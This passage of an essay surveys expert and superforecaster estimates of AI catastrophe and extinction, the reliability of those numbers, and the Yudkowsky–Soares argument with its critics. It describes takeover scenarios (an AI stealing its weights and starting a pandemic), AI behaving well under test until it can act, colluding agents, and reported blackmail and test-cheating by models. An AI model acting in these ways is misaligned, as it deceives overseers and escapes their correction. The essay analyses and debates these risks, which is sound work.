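If such an event does happen, the median forecast among both experts and superforecasters was a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' median probability that it happens, 62%, gives a rough overall chance for experts of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

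The Delphi panel of 272 experts gave higher near-term probabilities in late 2025, though it used a different definition of catastrophe. Experts estimated the probability of every level of severity for each risk in their own field, under two scenarios running to late 2030. One scenario assumes that organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks, and the other assumes pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

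Saeri and colleagues report that, if nothing changes, the experts' mean estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. A few very worried experts can raise these means. The highest was 21.5%, for "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems that can deceive, hack, design weapons or spread copies of themselves. Harm in this category can come from misuse, misalignment or an accident. Deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks followed at 21.0%, and the figure for the concentration of power in a few hands was 18.0%.

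With pragmatic mitigations, the figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to 12%. Competitive dynamics, in which developers or states race one another and release unsafe systems, fell from 16.6% to 7%. Misalignment fell by eight points to 9%. Three other risks also stayed above 10%: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%. The experts evidently thought that sensible precautions would help a lot but leave considerable danger. Each expert may have imagined different precautions, because the researchers deliberately kept the description of this scenario short.

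The researchers did not ask the experts how likely it was that at least one of the 18 risks would occur, so the estimates for individual risks do not show that the experts thought some catastrophe almost certain. If each risk had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 85% (1 − 0.9^18) if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they always occurred together. The researchers think the risks are probably correlated. Some also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone design a pathogen could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

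The Delphi estimates still look high next to LEAP's. LEAP's experts implied about a 16% chance of a major harm event by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone, with a far higher death threshold. The estimates differ partly because the Delphi experts could also count losses that build up over several events, and intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy. The rest of the difference probably reflects who answered and how the researchers asked. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

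LEAP's forecasters also considered the spread of authoritarianism, a harm that might kill nobody. Among the ten largest economies, only China and Russia are currently authoritarian, according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. The other eight include the United States, Germany, Japan and India. When the Forecasting Research Institute made no assumption about AI, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states to stay at about two through 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that at least three would. Forecasters who gave higher estimates argued that AI strengthens the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

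Their forecasts for cybercrime were less dramatic but nearer in time. The median expert predicted that losses reported to the FBI would reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Even the lower figure is more than double the 2025 total. The median expert also gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach at least $93 billion if progress is rapid. Many experts named AI-enabled deception as a main cause, including deepfakes (convincing fake audio or video) and messages tailored to each victim.

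### What experts worry about and what they want done

Asking experts what worries them gives a different picture from asking for probabilities. A team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that the answers suggest researchers are not especially concerned about this threat. The team had expected researchers to differ markedly from the public, but found that the two groups had similar views about which risks matter. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the team's complaint that the wide range of views among researchers is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

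This is consistent with a 5% median estimate of the chance of extinction. A researcher may hold that estimate and still name false information first, because it is already spreading. An open question measures what comes to mind, and people are less likely to think of something that has not happened yet.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked respondents how much concern each of eleven AI scenarios deserved. False information ranked first, followed by the manipulation of public opinion, which 79% thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. The share was 73% both for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people and for AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share of respondents who expressed extreme concern.

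Experts on the Delphi panel differed over which risks concerned them most. When Saeri and colleagues asked all of them to choose their top three concerns for the next five years, only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer. Concentration of power followed at 23.5%, and disinformation and influence campaigns at 22.1%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but only twentieth by severity. The researchers suggest that experts may have considered something the severity scale didn't measure, or that unfamiliar risks outside their own field may have stood out to them.

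In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of the researchers who answered the question said people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Yet 70% thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did, up from 49% in 2016.

*AI and the Future of National Security*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes a survey of 111 national security professionals, including former US Under Secretaries and retired flag officers. The survey is part of a project that IST launched in October 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI. A majority judged the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuing global AI leadership, according to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). An official who would accept a 0.1% risk and thinks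 it is 0.2% would give the same answer as one who would accept 10% and thinks it is 20%. The result is therefore better evidence of whether respondents find current policy acceptable than of how likely they think a disaster is.

Researchers may also have become more supportive of slowing AI development. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower progress, 39% faster progress and 27% the current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). The two surveys asked different questions, so they are only weak evidence that views have changed.

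LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as a restriction on initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

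### The results side by side

The percentages below are medians unless the table gives another measure. They refer to different harms and dates, so any ranking of the groups from most to least worried has to account for those differences.

| Source | Who answered, and when | What they judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Published AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 5%, or 10% when the question specified loss of control |
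| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | AI experts and superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% and 0.38% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Experts and superforecasters, 2022 | Global catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 12% and 2.13% |
| Summit on Existential Security | 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
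| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | AI experts, May to June 2026 | Global catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | AI experts, superforecasters and the public, May to June 2026 | Major harm event by the end of 2050 | 62%, 70% and 35% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | AI experts, May to June 2026 | At least two more authoritarian states among the top ten economies by 2040, if progress is rapid | About 25% |
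| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts, late 2025 | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities by late 2030 | Mean of 21.5%, or 12% with mitigations |
| Karanam | More than 4,000 AI researchers, published 2025 | Greatest worry about AI, in their own words | Existential threat not a leading concern |
| Institute for Security and Technology | 111 national security experts, published September 2026 | Whether the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe is tolerable | A majority put it at or above their limit |

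### Who gives high numbers and who gives low ones

People who are more involved in studying existential risk tend to give higher estimates for the worst outcomes. The summit attendees' median was about 65 times the superforecasters' median for extinction, although the attendees' question also covered disempowerment and may have included other causes. The median for published AI researchers falls between the two. This pattern has at least two possible explanations. People who study the arguments may come to find them convincing, or people who already find them convincing may choose to work in the field.

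The gap between experts and superforecasters narrows as the harm gets smaller. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and nearly six times for global catastrophe. In LEAP's 2026 survey, superforecasters gave the higher estimate for a major harm event. The two panels had different members and met four years apart, so the size of the harm may not explain all of the change. Still, the results suggest that superforecasters accept that AI will do serious damage and mainly doubt that the damage will grow until it threatens everyone.

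The AI Impacts and Delphi results both place weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration or abuse of power, and false information near the top. LEAP's forecasters also stressed cyberattacks. People can cause all of these harms with AI systems that do exactly what they are told.

There is less agreement about AI systems that act against people's wishes. In 2023, AI Impacts asked survey respondents how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median respondent gave only one trait, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance. The argument that AI could cause human extinction depends more on that trait than on any of the others.

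## How far the survey numbers can be trusted

Many people now see the percentages from these surveys without seeing the questions behind them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that September, when millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. A resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew over 110 million views. Researchers have measured several faults in these numbers and found that some are small, but the hardest to fix is that nobody can check a forecast of extinction.

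### Percentages and odds

The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. In a follow-up to the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) surveyed college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5%. They later gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

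If AI researchers react the same way, their 5% median might be a poor guide to what they believe, but Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts this. A researcher who thought the risk was 0.0001% and felt they had to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if all of them meant a tiny number. Grace knows of only one study that found the effect, and it is unclear which format gives more reliable answers. If reflection pushed people towards tiny probabilities, respondents who had thought hard about the subject should give lower numbers, but theirs are similar or somewhat higher.

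These are good arguments against a rounding error but weaker ones against anchoring, in which people without a firm opinion take a cue from the question. Someone with no settled view could sincerely give one answer on a scale from 0 to 100 and a different one when shown a list of lightning deaths.

The format may explain part of the drop. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20", so they may give a lower probability when expressing the same worry as odds. This effect seems too small to explain a 750,000-fold drop, and the examples probably explain much of the remaining difference. Repeating the experiment with AI researchers would show how much their estimates depend on the format.

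Some researchers object to the AI Impacts questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some told respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

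Dietterich's objection applies to the question about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes. The most common extinction question was only about "future AI advances", without the assumption he objects to, and its median answer was also 5%. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer, because two people who write 5% may be imagining entirely different events.

### What the 5% includes

Because the extinction question also covered permanent disempowerment, the median for literal extinction could be far lower than 5%.

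Grace acknowledges that some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, and she sees some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the total. She combined the outcomes to cover every future that would effectively end humanity. That is a sensible reason, but the headlines in January 2024 mostly said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

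The 2022 tournament avoided the problem by asking about extinction separately, but only 29 AI experts answered.

### Medians and means

The AI Impacts answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and people sometimes quote one or the other as "the" expert estimate. A small invented sample shows how both can be correct. Suppose nine researchers give these probabilities:

0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30%, 80%

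The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The nine answers add up to 144, so the mean is 16%. If the person who said 80% had not replied, the mean would have been 8% and the median 3.5%.

The median better describes a typical researcher, but the mean can still be useful for a decision. A minister who thought each of the nine equally likely to be right would put the chance at the mean, 16%.

### Who answers

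AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 15% of them answered. The UCL survey, in which existential threats were not a leading worry, had a response rate of 4%. Katja Grace of AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, though that analysis would predict only about 10% for a survey sent to as many people as hers.

A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. The AI Impacts invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Extinction first came up on the third page of questions. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end.

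The best evidence against a large bias is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. These respondents are very unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on the survey because they were worried about extinction.

If respondents who have barely thought about the subject give the same median estimate as everyone else, that figure probably doesn't reflect much study. Dietterich suspects that few respondents do a careful risk analysis, and the survey did not require them to justify their numbers.

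Other biases are smaller or harder to measure. Women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as researchers overall, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia were also less likely to respond, but they rated extinction or disempowerment as more likely. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspects that busy senior people often do. She also points out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

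About half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more. Even if every researcher who did not reply thought the risk was zero, about 7% of those contacted would still have given an answer that high. Grace published the results partly to disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and 7% is enough to do that, though it would not show what the typical researcher thinks.

Self-selection is a much bigger problem for some of the other groups. People who attend a summit on existential security have usually already decided that the subject deserves their time, so their 25% median reflects the views of a movement's leaders. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

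The Harvard audience also shows how easily such estimates move. The event was about an hour of talk, moderated conversation and questions with Nate Soares, who co-wrote the study and argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The study cannot show whether the newcomers learned something or were agreeing with a persuasive speaker.

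### Two forecasts for 2030

The Delphi panel gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The two estimates are compatible, even though the first is about 60 times the second.

| | Delphi study | 2022 tournament |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm | Deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years |
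| Scenario | No additional measures against AI risks | No scenario specified |
| Type of average | Mean | Median |
| Period | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 2022 to 2030 |
| Panel | Experts on this risk, from a panel of 272 | 30 AI experts |

The threshold probably matters most. A catastrophe in the tournament's sense means roughly 800 million deaths, so it would easily count as one in the Delphi study, while most Delphi catastrophes would fall far short of the tournament's definition. For example, a single expert could hold all of these views about the years to 2030:

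- a 15% chance of losses above $100 billion with few deaths;
- a 4% chance of intangible harm on the scale of a global collapse of democracy;
- a 2.15% chance of an event that kills between 1 million and 800 million people;
- a 0.35% chance of an event that kills more than that.

These add up to 21.5%. The expert would give the Delphi panel's answer to one question and the tournament's answer to the other.

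Most of the other differences also raise the Delphi figure. The Delphi scenario rules out new precautions, whereas the tournament's forecasters could assume that governments would react. The Delphi figure is a mean, which a few very worried people can raise, and its experts had seen three more years of AI progress. The length of the forecast period raises the tournament's figure instead, because its forecasts covered about eight years rather than five.

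Two compatible figures can both be wrong. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have focused on the kind of harm that was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss. Their scale also seems to have a gap. As they describe it, "severe" losses end at $10 billion and catastrophic ones begin above $100 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had to round it up or down.

### The forecasters' record so far

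By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three tests of language models, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

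The four misses in the same direction all concern the same technology, so they may reflect a single mistake. The forecasters were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

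The correlations between forecasters' accuracy and their views of the long-term risks were all close to zero, so neither people who are worried about these risks nor people who aren't can claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

The superforecasters gave extinction a low probability partly because they expected AI to advance slowly, but that doesn't explain all of their disagreement with AI experts. A survey after the tournament partly tested this. Hadshar reports that, when asked to assume AGI by 2070, superforecasters raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, while AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Even with AGI assumed, the superforecasters' estimate was a sixth of the experts'.

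For questions about the years after 2030, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, because the outcomes would not be known for too long. The AI experts who did this best gave a median of 3% for a global catastrophe from AI by 2100, against 12% for all the AI experts. This is weak evidence for the lower figure, because there were only five people in the group and being good at predicting other people's forecasts may not make someone good at predicting events as far off as 2100.

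### The LEAP question that went wrong

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its LEAP panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The blogger titotal showed, in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, that the institute had instead asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that "rapid" best described the progress made.

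An expert's own probability can differ a good deal from her forecast of the panel's vote. Suppose she thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the share choosing "rapid" is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Some panellists probably skipped this reasoning and gave their own probability, as at least one superforecaster admitted doing. The published average therefore mixes answers to at least two questions.

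The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the question by arguing that a vote can be scored in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. It also said that the error did not greatly affect its main findings. titotal accepts that the problem affects only one of 18 questions, and suggests asking for the probability directly and adding a separate question that can be scored.

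LEAP's 2026 forecasts of catastrophe are not affected in the same way, because LEAP told experts to assume slow or rapid progress. But combining those forecasts into a single number requires a probability for each scenario, which the 2025 question did not provide.

### Whether governments should use these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on such estimates. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining counts of small impacts with physics. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no similar past cases and no tested theory, so they can only offer their judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%.

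Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record would not show which forecasters to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who is just as good but never gives a number below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Their forecasts would differ only on very unlikely events, and their scores under a common scoring rule would be so close that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart.

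They suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They deliberately set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI. This is a political principle, and people who consider the risk serious have little reason to accept it.

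The main reply is that governments cannot avoid guessing. Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament, points out in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on forecasts too, such as their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar argument using the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Grace agrees, though she would rather people respond to her survey with urgent further analysis than act on its exact figures.

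Hickman adds that numbers are clearer than words like "negligible" and let people track how opinion changes. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, and the invasion came on 24 February. Unlike an extinction forecast, that forecast could be checked within weeks. Numbers can also be unclear. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put her P(doom) at only 15%.

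Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that these estimates cannot justify a drastic policy by themselves. A ban on building more capable AI might look reasonable at the experts' 3% and excessive at the superforecasters' 0.38%, and nobody can show which figure is closer to the truth. Smaller decisions depend less on which figure is right. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

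## The view that extinction is the likely outcome of superintelligence

A few researchers put the probability of extinction far higher than any of the survey groups did. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded in 2000, originally to build a superintelligence. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further and says that nobody could ever control a superintelligence.

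### The estimates and their conditions

The magazine Arc gives Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of extinction as 99.5% and Soares's as "above 95 percent". In *The Problem*, first posted in February 2025, MIRI's research leaders put the chance "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, an October 2025 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares called building superintelligence any time soon "a death sentence". Yampolskiy answered "Keep adding nines" when an interviewer from Info-Tech Research Group asked whether he really put the chance of extinction from AI within a hundred years at 99.99%.

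The MIRI figures apply only if companies go ahead and governments do not stop them. Someone could accept 95% for that case, think there is a 60% chance that governments will prevent it, and put the overall risk by this route at 0.95 × 0.4 = 38%. In September 2026, Axios reported, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a figure of more than 10% within a decade. His figure does not depend on that condition, so it differs from MIRI's by less than it seems to.

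### The argument in five premises

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares never set out their premises cleanly. This is a reconstruction:

1. Training does not let developers choose a system's goals precisely.
2. Few of the goals a superintelligence might end up with leave room for people to survive.
3. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
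4. Safety methods that work on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones.
5. The first serious failure could kill everyone, so there may be no second attempt.

### Goals that nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares say developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. Engineers set up billions of numbers and an algorithm adjusts them during training, but nobody can tell from the finished numbers how the system will behave. MIRI distinguishes two resulting problems. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue. Inner alignment means getting a chosen goal into the system, and MIRI thinks developers are so far from solving this that they could not reliably install even a bad goal.

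The main analogy is to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, and a taste for sugar and fat helped them eat well. But people did not acquire the goal of spreading their genes, and once they had the technology, they invented junk food and contraception. An AI system might similarly acquire drives that go along with helpfulness during training but no longer do so later.

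Soares sees a small example in the court cases that chatbots invent. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and a brief with made-up citations resembles a real brief much more than "I don't know" does. The model may therefore keep inventing cases even after a user tells it to stop.

Barnett and colleagues think evolution is the wrong comparison for AI training. They founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a stake in the outcome, but their point is good. Natural selection can act only on genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life, whereas training directly adjusts every number in the network. They compare training to upbringing, in which a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

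Today's models also mostly behave well. *Alignment will happen by default*, an essay from November 2025, likens them to the world's smartest 12-year-old, nice and somewhat naive, and argues that more intensive training hasn't changed this. Soares replies that a system that cares about people and a system with odd drives that happen to overlap with helpfulness would look the same in ordinary use, so unusual cases are more informative. He points to chatbots that have encouraged users' delusions. When asked about such a person in the abstract, they say he should get some sleep, but in a long conversation with him they tell him he is the chosen one.

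Mythos 5's attack on a software maintainer in July 2026 showed the same gap between a model's statements and its actions. Yudkowsky and Soares cite earlier cases of blackmail, flattery and cheating on coding tasks as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues call those cases human behaviour, and they would probably describe the Mythos 5 attack the same way.

Another result can support either side. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* had objected that the book never shows why a capable AI must come to want anything. A later note concedes that an Anthropic experiment may be a first sign of an AI doing so. When models grading transcripts believed that a negative grade would get a transcript's author "punished", they graded positively about 74% of the time. When they believed a positive grade would bring the punishment, they did so 3% of the time. The models apparently had a preference that interfered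 with their task, but it was a preference for sparing the author.

The evidence supports the claim that developers cannot choose an AI's goals precisely. It gives much less support to the claim that the resulting goals will have almost nothing to do with human values, and the rest of the argument depends on something close to this second claim.

### Why people would die as a side effect

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a superintelligence to hate anyone. Soares compares people to ants that die when a skyscraper goes up. The builders want the land and have nothing against the ants.

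MIRI uses the idea of instrumental convergence to describe three ways a superintelligence could cause human extinction. People need air, water, food and sunlight, and a superintelligence could use the same matter and energy for almost any other purpose. People could also build a second superintelligence with different goals, which would give the first a reason to remove them. Even a system that had no use for people's resources and faced no threat from them might build factories and power plants so quickly that the waste heat made the planet uninhabitable.

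Some hope that a superintelligence would spare people because it could gain by trading with them. The economic law of comparative advantage implies that even a partner who is better at everything can gain from trade, because each side can specialise. MIRI answers that this no longer protects the weaker side once the stronger one would gain more by taking its resources than by trading.

Horses still exist because some people like them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares accepts that an AI that enjoyed having people around in this way would not kill them. It might not have to care very much, because the Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's output, and a superintelligence that could use the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth alone.

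*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that a system that acts nice 95% of the time need not be 95% nice. Soares gives the example of wolves, which people cared about a little and bred into dogs that suited them better. A superintelligence with a slight interest in something like people might do the same to humanity, which he considers a horror story.

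MIRI also compares possible goals to lottery tickets, most of which lose. The comparison shows that good and bad outcomes aren't equally likely just because an AI's goals are unknown, but it doesn't show that a bad outcome is nearly certain, because training does not draw goals at random. Almost no random string of letters is an English sentence, yet someone who has learned English reliably produces them. How well this premise supports a prediction of extinction therefore depends on how closely training ties a system's goals to human ones.

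### Whether a superintelligence would win

As a minimum, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, doing about 190 years' worth of thinking in a week. MIRI admits that the scientists' technology would not advance that fast, since experiments take time, but it expects them to need fewer experiments and to choose quick ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the resulting conflict with humanity to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army.

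Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that intelligence is not the same as power. Three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describe Sable, a fictional AI that steals its own weights, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus argues that Sable could be stopped at each step. The company that built Sable could guard the weights better, the laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI monitors could read everything Sable writes.

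He also finds the world around Sable implausible because Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and face no meaningful regulations. AI reached that level of mathematics in November 2026, when it helped prove the hypothesis. By then, California had a law on catastrophic AI risk, and outside researchers were testing the leading models. The proof also shows that a system can reach this milestone without a takeover, though the authors never said that mathematical ability alone would be enough for one.

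Kraus also suggests that AIs could hold one another in check. By the time a superintelligence appears, there may be billions of other capable agents, and many of them might help people stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to steer those agents either, so the agents might cooperate with one another and leave people out. The attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of supposedly isolated agents joined forces, gives this reply some support. But those agents were all trying to pass the same test, and agents working for rival companies would have less in common. Kraus also thinks that even imperfect alignment might prevent large-scale collusion.

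### Whether there would be a second attempt

Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail and fixing what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will not work for superintelligence because of what they call the gap between before and after. Developers can test and correct an AI while it is too weak to kill everyone, but once it could succeed if it tried, every safeguard must already work. MIRI compares testing in advance to watching somebody play a board game to find out whether they would abuse power, because a system that understood its position would behave well until it had a real opportunity.

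Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between AI systems that people can control and systems that could take over the world. They say Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool but nowhere near powerful enough to take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, when they can resist control in some situations but people can still correct them in others. They add that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept releasing them, finding problems and fixing them.

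Collier, in *More Was Possible*, makes a related criticism from inside the field. She worries about superintelligence herself but thinks the book's certainty depends on a "fast takeoff", a rapid jump from below human ability to far above it, which the book mentions in two sentences of its introduction and never defends. She recalls that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years in that range.

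Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff, and Soares says that runaway self-improvement is "not central at all" to his. The book's online material illustrates this with an analogy to people who try to enslave young dragons. They argue that how quickly the dragons grow up makes little difference, because once they are mature "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you".

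A slow takeoff could let developers learn from the mistakes of moderately capable systems, an important benefit that the dragon analogy leaves out. Some of these systems would probably misjudge their chances, act too early and get caught. MIRI worries that people will see how clumsy these first attempts are and conclude that the behaviour is harmless. That may happen, but it is a prediction about how companies and governments will react, and they could react differently.

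Developers could also use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, and that people "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right. Kraus calls this rather bold. It seems possible for a system to contribute useful research while being safe enough to work with, and people can often check an idea they could not have thought of.

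### Whether the argument can be tested

Barnett and colleagues' most general criticism is that the theory is unfalsifiable, because Yudkowsky and Soares count misbehaviour by models as a warning but say that good behaviour in training proves little. In Collier's more specific version, the book treats the fact that developers grow AI systems as a reason to expect strange goals, but Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write the systems by hand.

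The charge of untestability is fair for the claim about a single attempt, because testing it would risk the disaster. It is less fair for the claim about goals. If model after model passed up real opportunities to cheat when it had no sign that anyone was watching, and researchers could read enough of the models' internal workings to see why, that would be strong evidence against the theory. The evidence from the 2026 incidents favors the theory instead. Barnett and colleagues also rely on an untested extrapolation, because all their examples of successful correction come from systems that could not have resisted it.

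Confidence that superintelligence would cause extinction is harder to defend than concern that it might. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen et al., 2026) sorts the ways humanity might survive into four kinds. Technical barriers could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research. If neither happens, powerful systems might have goals that lead them to spare humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that lack such goals. Once somebody has built a superintelligence, only the last two remain. To be 95% sure of extinction at that point, a person must be about 97.5% sure that each will fail, since 0.975 × 0.975 is roughly 0.95. Someone who is 80% sure that each will fail would put the chance of extinction at 64%.

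That lower figure would still justify great alarm. A sympathetic *Book Review* settles on a weaker version of the book's title, "If anyone builds it, everyone (probably) dies." Kraus thinks it is too early for either side to be confident, and adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

### Yampolskiy's claim that control is impossible

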